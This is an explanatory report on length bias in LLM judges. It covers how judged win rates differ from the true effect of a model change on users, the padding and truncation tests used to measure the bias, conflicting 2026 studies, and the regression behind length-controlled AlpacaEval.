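# Length bias in LLM judges, and whether the true effect of a model change can be recovered without human labels

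## What a judge's win rate measures and what one wants to know

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses other language models' answers, either by scoring a single answer or by picking the better of two answers to the same question. Developers use these judges to decide whether a model change has helped. A model change is any alteration that turns an old model A into a new model B, such as new weights, further training, a reworded system prompt or different settings. One known fault of these judges is length bias, the part of a judge's response to length that does not match what length is worth to users. If a judge favours long answers because they are long, a change that lengthens answers will score well whether or not it helps users.

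Developers adopted LLM judges because asking people is slow and expensive, so it matters whether they can recover the true effect of a change from the judge's verdicts, without human labels. Answering that question requires defining both "the true effect" and the judge's win rate.

### How LLM judging works

In the pairwise form, a developer collects a set of prompts, ideally ones like those that users send, and has both models answer each one. A program then puts each prompt and its two answers into a fixed template, the judge prompt, with instructions on what to look for and how to reply. One sample template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge consider "helpfulness, accuracy, and depth of explanation". Longer answers tend to have more depth of explanation, so a template like this may push verdicts towards longer answers, separately from any bias in the judge itself.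 The judge returns one verdict per pair.

The win rate is the average of those verdicts, expressed as a percentage. In AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the model under test and a baseline model both answer 805 fixed instructions. For each instruction, the verdict is the probability, given by a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo, that the tested model's answer is better. A model compared with itself gets 50%, and swapping the two models turns 60% into 40%, so a developer reads the distance from 50% as the size of the gain or loss.

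Some judge prompts force a choice and others allow a tie. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version with two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses a finer, five-step scale from clear loss to clear win, then converts the verdicts to 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win before averaging. After that step, a slight win counts as much as a clear one. A win rate counts the prompts a model wins and doesn't measure how much better its winning answers were.

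The order of the two answers also affects the verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave three LLM judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4, the most consistent of the three, reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. One can correct for this by randomising the order, or by running each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie. Neither method corrects for length bias, because length is a property of the answer itself.

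In the pointwise form, the judge sees one answer at a time and scores it, say from 1 to 10, or marks it correct or incorrect. The developer compares the mean scores of A and B. For MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 score each turn out of ten and averaged the 160 scores. A pointwise judge can also work from a reference answer, which helps where the judge is weak. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

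Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences, while pointwise scores suit jobs that need an absolute mark, such as the grading of student work in *RealMath-Eval* (2026). Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so pairwise judging scales poorly to a long leaderboard. They also warn that single scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The two forms can also disagree. In the MT-bench data, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched the ones implied by its single scores in 97% of first-turn cases where neither method gave a tie, but in only 70% when ties were included. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats disagreement between direct scores and pairwise verdicts as a reliability problem in its own right. The pairwise form is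 the natural choice for comparing one old model with one new one, so the win rate is the number to examine.

### Why developers use judges in place of people

A program can mark a multiple-choice test or run a test suite on a piece of code. But much of what people ask a chatbot for, such as advice, an explanation or a draft of a letter, has no answer key, because many different answers would be acceptable. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, and Gu and colleagues note that they do poorly on tasks like story generation. Adding more references would not solve the problem, because Dubois and colleagues observe that it is hard to collect a set diverse enough to cover the valid answers.

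People can judge such answers, but doing so is slow and expensive. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, estimates that human evaluation of a thousand items takes days and costs $1,000 or more, while an LLM judge takes a few hours and costs roughly $10 to $50. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that in several cases a judge working from a single rubric was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The human grading came from a small preliminary pilot, though, and they urge benchmark developers to check their judges against domain experts before relying on them. LLM judges are still clearly cheaper and faster, which matters in practice because a team that rewords its system prompt several times in a week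 can't wait days for results on each version.

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and human experts chose the same winner in 85% of the non-tied MT-bench votes, while two human experts agreed with each other in 81%. Results like these made it reasonable to use an LLM judge in place of a person. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends model-based graders as scalable and suited to open-ended tasks, but adds that they need calibration against human graders. By July 2026 automated grading, often by an LLM, was "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities, according to the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

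### The judge's preference, the raters' preference and the users' benefit

A sentence such as "B beats A on 56% of prompts" can refer to any of three quantities.

The judged win rate, p, is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers B. It depends on the judge and the judge prompt, so a different judge may have a different p for the same two models. The developer observes p directly, apart from random error due to which prompts were in the test set.

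Another quantity one might want to know is the share of prompts on which human raters would prefer B. Designers of judge benchmarks set out to approximate this share. A human reference label is a human verdict, used as the standard, on the same pair that the judge assessed. Dubois and colleagues formally define their judge as a predictor of the human annotator's label, so its win rate is supposed to match the preference rate that people would have given.

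The developer, however, wants to know whether users are better off. User utility is how much an answer benefits the person who asked for it, and the true preference rate, θ, is the share of prompts on which B serves users better than A. The true effect of the model change is θ minus 50%. Like any win rate, θ ignores margins, so a change that helps slightly on most prompts and does serious harm on a few can have a θ well above 50%. A developer whose product can do serious harm with a rare bad answer should want a different quantity. For ordinary comparisons of chat models, θ is a sensible target, and it is what a win rate is taken to measure.

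The literature often treats the last two as the same thing. Zheng and colleagues call human preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility". Dubois and colleagues treat votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, as only a "silver standard", since internet users may reward surface features over things like factual accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explicitly assume that human judgment is ground truth, and also assume that raters either agree or have a fixed rule for settling disagreements. That is a large simplification, since Zheng's experts disagreed with one another in about a fifth of non-tied votes, but it is useful because it separates the judge's errors from those of the people who check it. Human preference will therefore stand in for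 θ until the report discusses what human labels themselves measure.

That simplification leaves two numbers, p and θ, and the developer sees only p. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a raw win rate estimates how often the judge prefers an answer, which in general differs from how often people prefer it.

### A change that makes answers longer

In this invented example, a developer changes a model's system prompt, and the new version, B, gives answers 40% longer than the old version, A. The judge prefers B on 56% of prompts, but B serves users better on only 48%. Relative to an even 50% split, the judge's win rate therefore shows a 6-point gain when the change was really a 2-point loss.

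| | Share of prompts on which B wins | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Judged win rate, p | 56% | +6 points |
| True preference rate, θ | 48% | −2 points |

Suppose that the judge's excessive response to length accounts for the whole difference. An 8-point error of this kind is plausible. Dubois and colleagues moved one model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 22.9% to 64.3% by telling the model to be detailed instead of concise, and on the adversarial test pairs in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) the judge chose the longer answer far more often than the human labels did. The developer knows the 40% and the 56% but not the 48%, and on that evidence she would release B.

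An estimand is the quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate. Here it ought to be θ, over the whole range of prompts that users send. Evaluators often leave the estimand unstated, which causes trouble even when the judge isn't faulty. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, covers statistical models for AI evaluation and separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The developer in the example has a worse mismatch, because she estimated a fact about the judge and treated it as a fact about users.

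Sampling error is the part of an estimate's error that comes from using one sample of prompts rather than another. Another random draw of prompts would have given 55% or 58%. These errors fall in both directions and shrink as the sample grows. Systematic error, or bias in the statistical sense, is the part that would remain after averaging over many repetitions. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a pointwise judge that marks every answer correct and so gives every model an accuracy of 100%. In the invented example, the systematic error is 56 minus 48, or 8 points in B's favour.

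A confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that expresses sampling error. If one repeated the evaluation many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of the 95% intervals would contain the quantity that the procedure estimates. Suppose the developer used 805 prompts, as many as AlpacaEval has, and each verdict was a plain win or loss. The usual formula puts the interval at 56% plus or minus

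$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.56 \times 0.44}{805}} \approx 0.034,$$

which runs from 52.6% to 59.4%. All of it lies above 50%, so by ordinary standards the gain is statistically significant. The interval does its job perfectly well for p. The true figure of 48% lies outside it, and nothing in the calculation could have shown this, because the formula takes in only the judge's verdicts and their number.

A judge that usually agrees with people can still give a p far from θ, because agreement counts errors without regard to their direction. The gap between p and θ is the share of prompts on which the judge wrongly picks B, minus the share on which it wrongly picks A. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 85% of pairs, the figure from MT-bench. If 11.5 of its 15 errors per hundred prompts favour B and 3.5 favour A, a θ of 48% becomes a p of 56%. Small model changes are even harder to judge. Zheng and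 colleagues found that agreement between GPT-4 and people fell from nearly 100% to about 70% as the two models came closer in quality, and an old model and its slightly altered successor will usually be close. At 70% agreement there are 30 errors per hundred prompts, and a split of 19 to 11 in favour of B is enough to produce the same false gain.

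## How length bias is defined and measured

The invented example assumed that the whole 8-point gap between the judge's win rate and the true preference rate came from the judge giving too much weight to length. To check this kind of assumption, a developer needs a measurable definition of length bias and a test that separates it from the effects of other differences between long and short answers.

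### Comparing the judge with users

Take a set of prompts and an edit that makes an answer longer. Let J be the probability that the judge prefers the longer version to the original, and let U be the probability that the longer version serves the user better, counting a tie as half in both cases. The judge's length bias for that kind of edit is

$$\text{length bias} = J - U.$$

If the edit adds nothing useful, U is 50%, or somewhat less because the user has more to read. A judge that picks the longer version 70% of the time then has a bias of at least 20 points. If the edit restores the missing half of an explanation, U may be close to 100%, and a judge that nearly always picks the longer version has no bias. J can also be lower than U, in which case the judge penalises length that users would have valued.

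Length bias is more often called verbosity bias in the literature. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) defines it as favouring longer responses even when they are less clear, less accurate or of lower quality. This definition leaves out bias towards shorter responses, which the formula includes. The formula also shows that a judge's length bias varies with what the extra words are, which explains much of the disagreement between published measurements.

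A correlation between length and verdicts is not enough to show length bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* gives an example from LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs with human labels. On the ordinary pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was better 56% of the time according to the human labels, so the judge's mild preference for length was correct. On one group of adversarial pairs, where the worse answer was superficially attractive, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer only 40% of the time. But the longer answer was better in just 13% of those pairs, so the judge chose it 27 points too often even though it chose it less than half the time.

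Long answers also tend to have more headings and lists, and judges respond to those separately from length. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five LLM judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. Four of the judges chose the markdown version in 73% to 97% of cases, and GPT-4o chose it in 53%. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The human comparison is small, one annotator was the author, and the two annotators agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, but the gap between them and the first four judges is large. If a model change adds both headings and words, a developer could easily blame length for a gain that came from the headings.

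Length bias can also be confused with a preference for answers that look informative, which need not be longer than their rivals. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) defines informativeness as how richly an answer goes beyond a minimal reply, with explanations, facts, context or examples. It studies judges that assess answers to questions about images. In one example, the question asks for the name of a park, but the name doesn't appear in the photograph. One answer admits this and the other supplies a name. The judge picks the answer with the name, although the same model, asked the question directly, replies that the image doesn't give one.

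### Padding an answer without adding content

The most direct way to measure length bias is to lengthen an answer without adding anything of value, which keeps U fixed, and check whether the judge rates the longer version higher.

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test for length bias in 2023. They took answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-4 seldom preferred the padded version, while the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model, nearly always did. Repetition is easy to spot, and a judge that detects it may still reward subtler padding. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler, but when the added text was an authoritative-sounding clause with no content, it preferred the elaborated answer in 100% of pairs.

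Ye and colleagues automated the procedure. They built 500 pairs from mathematics and science questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and instructed a language model to lengthen an answer without going beyond the scope of the original. In their worked example, the longer answer is the worse one, so an unbiased judge should keep choosing the other. Their measure, the robustness rate, is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. A high rate is compatible with a mild bias in either direction, because a modest preference for length won't overturn a verdict if the better answer is clearly better, and a judge that penalizes padding will also keep its verdict. The edit can also change more than length. In the worked example, it turned a terse calculation into chatty prose with "ya know?" in it, and a judge might reasonably mark the answer down for its tone.

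Soumik measured length bias on pairs of answers that differed in length but not in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 base answers averaging 64 words, and expanded versions averaging 178 words that elaborated without adding facts, so the right verdict on each pair was a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter, so zero means no preference. With a simple judge prompt, the scores were +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding half the score to 50% gives the longer answer's win rate, which is 72% for Llama, 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Claude.

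The positive scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to be explained by chance. The other scores are less certain. Soumik gives no confidence intervals for them, and a score from 50 pairs has a margin of error of up to about ±0.28, depending on how often the judge declares a tie. Claude's score comes from a net difference of six pairs, and GPT-4o's from two. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the answer that was meant to be expanded was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept those pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the unpadded one.

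Nobody asked users about these pairs either. An explanation that adds no facts can still help a beginner. If these additions helped, U would be above 50%, and Llama and Gemini would be less biased than they look. If they were filler, users would probably prefer the short version, and Claude's −0.12 might reflect a correct preference rather than bias.

The judge prompt changed the results considerably. When Soumik required step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A combined method added a rubric, which included completeness and depth of reasoning, and ran each pair in both orders. It gave scores of +0.28 for GPT-4o, +0.14 for Claude and +0.56 for Llama. The same method raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%, so a developer can improve a judge's overall agreement with people while making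 it favour longer answers more. The sign of Claude's score depended on the instructions, so these results don't show that Claude judges prefer short answers in general.

### Cutting a complete answer short

A judge that doesn't prefer longer answers might still fail to detect when a short answer leaves something out. Truncation tests check for this. Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at a sentence boundary to about 40% of its length. With the simple prompt, Claude and the two Gemini judges chose the complete answer every time, GPT-4o missed one pair, and Llama missed three.

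This result is informative about length bias only alongside the padding result, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on this test. Llama favoured the longer text in both tests, as a judge that simply preferred length would. Claude favoured the complete answers but not the padded ones, which is the desired behaviour. None of the five judges behaved as if it ignored both length and completeness. Such a judge would show no preference on the padded pairs and would be right about half the time on the truncated ones.

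The truncation test is coarse, because cutting 60% of an answer usually leaves an obvious gap, whereas a real model change might drop only one caveat or step. The test is most useful for checking attempts to remove length bias. If a developer tells the judge to disregard length and its accuracy on truncated answers then falls, the instruction has also made the judge worse at noticing missing content.

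### Comparing accuracy on long and short winners

Padding and truncation both require artificial answers. With human reference labels, one can measure the bias on natural answers by splitting the pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter. Zou and colleagues define length bias as the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. A positive difference means that the judge is more accurate when the better answer is longer.

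The invented example shows how large a difference in accuracy to expect. Suppose B's answer is longer on every prompt. B is truly better on 48 of every 100 prompts, and the judge wrongly picks A on 3.5 of those, so its accuracy when B is better is 44.5 out of 48, or 93%. A is better on the other 52, and the judge wrongly picks B on 11.5 of those, for an accuracy of 78%. This 15-point gap in accuracy produces the 8-point error in the win rate.

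An accuracy gap doesn't prove length bias, though, because the pairs that the shorter answer wins may be harder to judge. The longer answer may usually win because the shorter one omits something obvious, while the shorter answer may usually win because the longer one contains a subtle mistake. Even an unbiased judge would do worse on the second kind of pair. Any preference for length among the people who supplied the labels also carries over into the measure, because Zou and colleagues, like most users of such tests, treat the annotators as unbiased.

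The mix of pairs also affects a judge's overall accuracy. If the longer answer is better in most of a test set, a judge can score well by favouring length. Zou and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with informativeness. In one of their benchmarks, the less informative answer was better in only 32% of pairs, and several judges scored above 65%. When they resampled the data to raise that share to half, accuracy dropped to around 55%, not much better than guessing. In a test set balanced on length, the longer answer is better in half the pairs, so always choosing it would give exactly 50% accuracy. Balancing stops length bias from inflating a judge's accuracy, but a developer still has to split the results by length to measure the bias.

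*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is objectively right and the other is wrong, so the label doesn't depend on a rater's taste. GPT-4o wrote both answers, which keeps their style similar and gives judges fewer superficial cues. The two answers may still differ in length, so anyone using JudgeBench to study length bias should count how often the right answer is longer. Overall accuracy doesn't measure length bias, because a judge can also score poorly when the problems are too hard for it. GPT-4o scored 51% with a plain judge prompt, and it had just as much trouble solving the problems itself.

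### Why the 2026 results disagree

The largest recent audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to show that length bias has almost disappeared. In March and April 2026, the researchers tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench. They measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. The highest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They concluded that length bias no longer needs a prominent place when validating judges with standard pairwise prompts, but warned against extending the result to other prompts and tasks.

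*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* finds more mixed results across fifteen judges. Each test answer is made up of true and false statements, so the number of false ones determines its quality. About half the answers also include elaboration that adds no content, assigned independently of quality. A statistical model estimates how much this elaboration adds to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer. This coefficient was +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, which means an elaborated answer would beat an equally good plain one about 86% of the time. Four other inexpensive judges had coefficients between +0.98 and +1.45. Most of the frontier judges, the most capable ones, were much closer to zero, with +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8.

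Several judges appear in more than one of the three studies. A dash means that the study didn't include the judge.

| Judge | Padding score (−1 to +1) | Length–verdict correlation | Elaboration coefficient (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.001 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.003 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.001 | – |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.003 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.004 | – |
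| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.010 | +0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 0.003 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | – | 0.003 | +0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 0.007 | −0.50 |

The audit includes all five of Soumik's judges, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. The companies may have changed some hosted models since his runs in April to June 2025, but a more likely explanation is that the tests measured different things.

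Measured length bias depends most on the choice of pairs. The answers in a padding test are equally good, so the judge has little besides length to go on and any preference for length shows clearly. MT-Bench pairs are natural answers that often differ in quality, and a large difference in quality will decide the verdict regardless of length. A developer comparing an old model with a slightly altered one will have many pairs of similar quality, which makes her case closer to the padding test, although her answers will differ in more than padding.

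The audit's metric, raw correlation, mixes the judge's bias with any real link between length and quality. If better answers in a test set tend to be longer, a perfect judge would show a positive correlation, and a judge that unfairly penalizes length might show none. We would need the same correlation for the human labels to tell whether 0.003 is too high, too low or right, but the audit's table of bias results covers only the judges. The values are also surprisingly small. A judge that chose the longer answer 56% of the time would have a correlation of about 0.12 if the calculation used only which answer was longer, and somewhat less if it used the size of the difference. Values near 0.003 therefore imply almost no linear relation between length and verdict in any of 21 quite different judges. Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, and it would be worth checking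 the calculation against them before relying on it.

The studies also gave their judges different instructions. Norman and colleagues used one judge prompt and switched off or limited any built-in reasoning. Asking for reasoning raised the padding score for four of Soumik's five judges, so Norman and colleagues may have tested their judges in the condition where length had the least influence.

The finding that frontier judges have no length bias also needs qualification, because several of them had positive coefficients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a coefficient of +0.46, which means it would pick the more elaborate of two equally good answers 61% of the time. This bias did not harm the final ranking. The task was to find the five best answers out of thirty, and only those five contained no false statements, so a judge that reliably spots errors will find them even if it favours more elaborate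 answers. It could still choose wrongly between two answers that are both free of errors, which is the common case when a developer compares good models. The frontier results also come from only one to three sets of thirty answers per judge, with just one set for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Not all the small judges were strongly biased towards length, since Phi-4, a small open model tested on ten sets, had a coefficient of only +0.34.

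In these measurements, some judges, including a strong one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewarded elaboration that added no facts. Newer and more capable judges probably do so less, but the evidence is thin, and the audit's judges all came out in March 2026 or earlier. The bias also depends on the judge prompt and on what a model change adds to the answers, so a developer can't look it up in a table like the one above. She would have to test her own judge with her own prompt.

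### Why a judge might favour length

One proposed cause of length bias is preference training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that raters preferred. If raters tend to choose longer answers, the model may learn to associate length with quality and keep doing so when it acts as a judge. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that longer texts tend to get higher human scores in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, and higher ranks in Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt. Tan and colleagues warn that human raters faced with hard questions may favour an answer simply because it is longer. This evidence is indirect, because it shows that preference data can contain the pattern but not that judges learned it there. A better test would compare the same model before and after preference training on the same padded pairs. Preference training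 can't be the whole explanation, because chat models generally go through it, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B have opposite length preferences.

The other main proposal is that judges use length as a cue to something they value, such as information. The most relevant evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who compared each judge's accuracy when the better answer was the more informative one with its accuracy when it was the less informative one. On one benchmark, equalising the lengths of the answers reduced the gap from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Length therefore accounted for part of the gap, but most of it remained. They infer that informativeness is the root cause of length bias, which goes further than their experiment shows, because it varied informativeness only while holding length fixed. To show that length has no effect of its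 own, they would also have to vary length while holding informativeness fixed.

The padding tests come close to doing that and lend the idea some support. GPT-4o-mini rewarded empty clauses that sounded authoritative and penalised obvious filler, so it seems to have responded more to the appearance of substance than to word count. This result also counts against the suggestion that judges treat length as a sign of effort, since obvious filler should then earn some credit too. However, the result comes from one judge, and the experiments of Zou and colleagues all involve images.

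Judge prompts that ask for depth, like the sample template described earlier, may also account for some of the preference. Rewriting the criteria might reduce this part of the bias but wouldn't necessarily remove the rest, because GPT-4o's padding score rose by 0.30 when Soumik asked only for step-by-step analysis, without a rubric that mentioned depth or completeness.

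## Length control and the question it answers

A padding test measures length bias on pairs of answers built for the purpose. A developer comparing two models has only the models' own answers, which differ in length and in many other ways. The usual remedy is length control, a statistical adjustment that estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It takes little computation and no human labels, and several leaderboards use it. Whether it recovers the true effect of a model change depends on what the adjusted win rate estimates.

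### Length as a step between the change and the verdict

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In the developer's graph, arrows run from the model change to the content and length of the answers, and from each of those to the judge's verdict and to user utility. Content and length also affect each other, because covering more material takes more words and a word limit forces some content out. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses a similar graph for reward models, which score answers during preference training. In that graph, content and length are interacting causes of the answer, and the answer determines the score.

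When both models answer every prompt, length is a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. People often call it a confounder, and *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes length control as removing a "confounding factor". Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If a company sent its harder questions to model B, difficulty would be a confounder, because it would affect both which model answered and how good the answer was. Length comes after the choice of model, so it can't affect that choice. Dubois and colleagues use both terms, but they base their method on treating length as a mediator, which they call "undesirable".

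Removing a confounder's influence brings an estimate closer to the effect of the treatment, but removing a mediator's influence removes part of that effect. *Direct and Indirect Effects* gives a standard example from Hesslow. A birth control pill may directly raise a woman's risk of thrombosis, but it also lowers her risk by preventing pregnancy, which can itself lead to thrombosis. A woman deciding whether to take the pill needs to know the net effect, while a chemist trying to make the pill safer may want to know only the direct effect.

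Two definitions capture these two questions. Let Y(1) be the outcome with the change and Y(0) the outcome without it. The total effect is

$$E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)].$$

Now let Y(1, m) and Y(0, m) be the outcomes if someone also set the mediator to the value m in both cases. The controlled direct effect is

$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1,m)] - E[Y(0,m)].$$

The controlled direct effect can differ from one value of m to another. A new model might be better than the old one at 500 words and no better at 50. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* warns that when this happens, subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't give a meaningful "effect through the mediator". So a developer can't generally subtract the length-controlled win rate from the raw one and treat the difference as the contribution of length.

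In a pairwise comparison, a win rate of 50% means no effect. The total effect on the judge is therefore p minus 50%, and the controlled direct effect on the judge is the win rate at equal length minus 50%. The effects on users are defined the same way, with user utility as the outcome. The developer wants to know the total effect on users, which is θ minus 50%. In the invented example, p was 56% and θ was 48%. Suppose also that, at equal length, both the judge and the users would favour B 45% of the time.

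| | Answers as the models give them | Answers held to equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers B | 56% | 45% |
| B serves users better | 48% | 45% |

The extra length is worth 3 points to users, but the judge gives B 11 points for it, so the length bias is 8 points. Length control removes all 11, which turns an estimate 8 points too high into one 3 points too low. In this example, the new estimate is closer and has the right sign. But the size of the remaining error depends on how much the extra length is worth to users, which the top row doesn't show.

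### Padding, a safety warning and a worked solution

Suppose first that the change only adds padding. The extra words don't help users, so the two figures in the bottom row are the same, or the left one is slightly lower because users spend time reading the padding. If the judge is otherwise sound, the length-controlled win rate is about right.

Now suppose that the change only makes the model add a warning when a question calls for one, say about a dangerous drug interaction. One prompt in five needs the warning. B serves users better on 95% of those prompts, and the two models are level on the rest, so θ is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%, or 59%. A perfect judge would also report 59%. In the developer's data, B usually wins when its answer is longer and breaks even when the lengths are equal. A regression on length will therefore attribute the wins to length and estimate a win rate near 50% at equal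 length. Although the judge had no length bias, the correction introduces an error of about 9 points, which removes the whole benefit of the change from the estimate.

The same problem arose in a real case where training made answers shorter instead of longer. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write in a plainer, shorter style, which cut its median answer from about 1,480 characters to about 150. The share of answers about securities that included required disclosures, such as the warning that investors may lose their principal, fell by about 22 percentage points. When Han adjusted for length in a regression, the effect changed sign, as if the shorter style had improved disclosure. Han discarded that result, arguing that length is a consequence of the training and that adjusting for it over-corrects.

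Han instead told the original and retrained models how long to make their answers. At 400 and 800 characters, the retrained model's disclosure rate was still 3 to 5 points lower than the original's. At 100 and 200 characters, Han detected no difference. These figures are close to controlled direct effects and vary with the length chosen. They are far smaller than the 22-point drop that a user of the retrained model would see. A text-matching program counted the disclosures, so the results didn't depend on a judge's preferences. However, Han can't confirm from the records which model served the disclosure runs.

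A fuller worked solution to a mathematics problem is harder to classify. An extra 200 words of steps may help a stuck student a lot but slightly inconvenience an engineer who only wants the number. The right allowance for length therefore depends on who sends the prompts, but a correction with one length coefficient for the whole comparison makes the same allowance for both users.

### The regression in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

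AlpacaEval's designers did not control for length at first because people had shown similar biases in the data they analysed. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models wordier. In response, Dubois and colleagues asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's outputs were as long as the baseline's.

Their method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a tested model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the probability that the judge prefers m is

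$$\text{logistic}\left(\alpha_m - \alpha_b + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first term, the difference between the α's, is the general strength of the tested model relative to the baseline. In the second term, ℓ is the length of an answer and s is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function is roughly a straight line near zero and flattens towards 1 and −1, so adding a hundred words to an answer matters less if it is already much longer than the other. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each tested model, measures how strongly verdicts depend on length. In the third term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ's allow the effect of difficulty to differ between models.

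The difficulty values come from a joint regression across the whole leaderboard. The other coefficients come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone's existing score. To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length difference to zero, which removes the second term, and averages the remaining probabilities over the instructions:

$$100 \times E_x\left[\text{logistic}\big(\alpha_m - \alpha_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\right].$$

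The result is symmetric, like the raw win rate, and 50% still means no difference. In the invented example, for the win rate to fall from 56% to 45%, the length term must contribute about 0.44 to the log-odds on average.

A developer can game a regression like this by cutting every bad answer to a few characters and leaving the good ones at normal length. The short answers nearly always lose, the regression attributes those losses to length, and it predicts that the model would do well if its answers were longer. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They therefore added regularisation, a penalty on large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model's weakness first and to length second. The penalty lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, which is still 8.5 points above the raw win rate,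 but they report that it had an imperceptible effect on models whose outputs had not been manipulated.

The weakness behind the attack also affects honest comparisons. The regression estimates the effect of length from how length differences vary across prompts, and they vary little if a change makes every answer longer by a similar amount. If the average difference is twice the standard deviation, for instance, tanh lies between 0.76 and 0.995 for most prompts. The length term is then nearly constant, and the fit can hardly distinguish it from the model's general strength. The penalty on φ largely determines how credit is divided between the two. The developer in the example could easily have this problem, since the new system prompt lengthens all answers.

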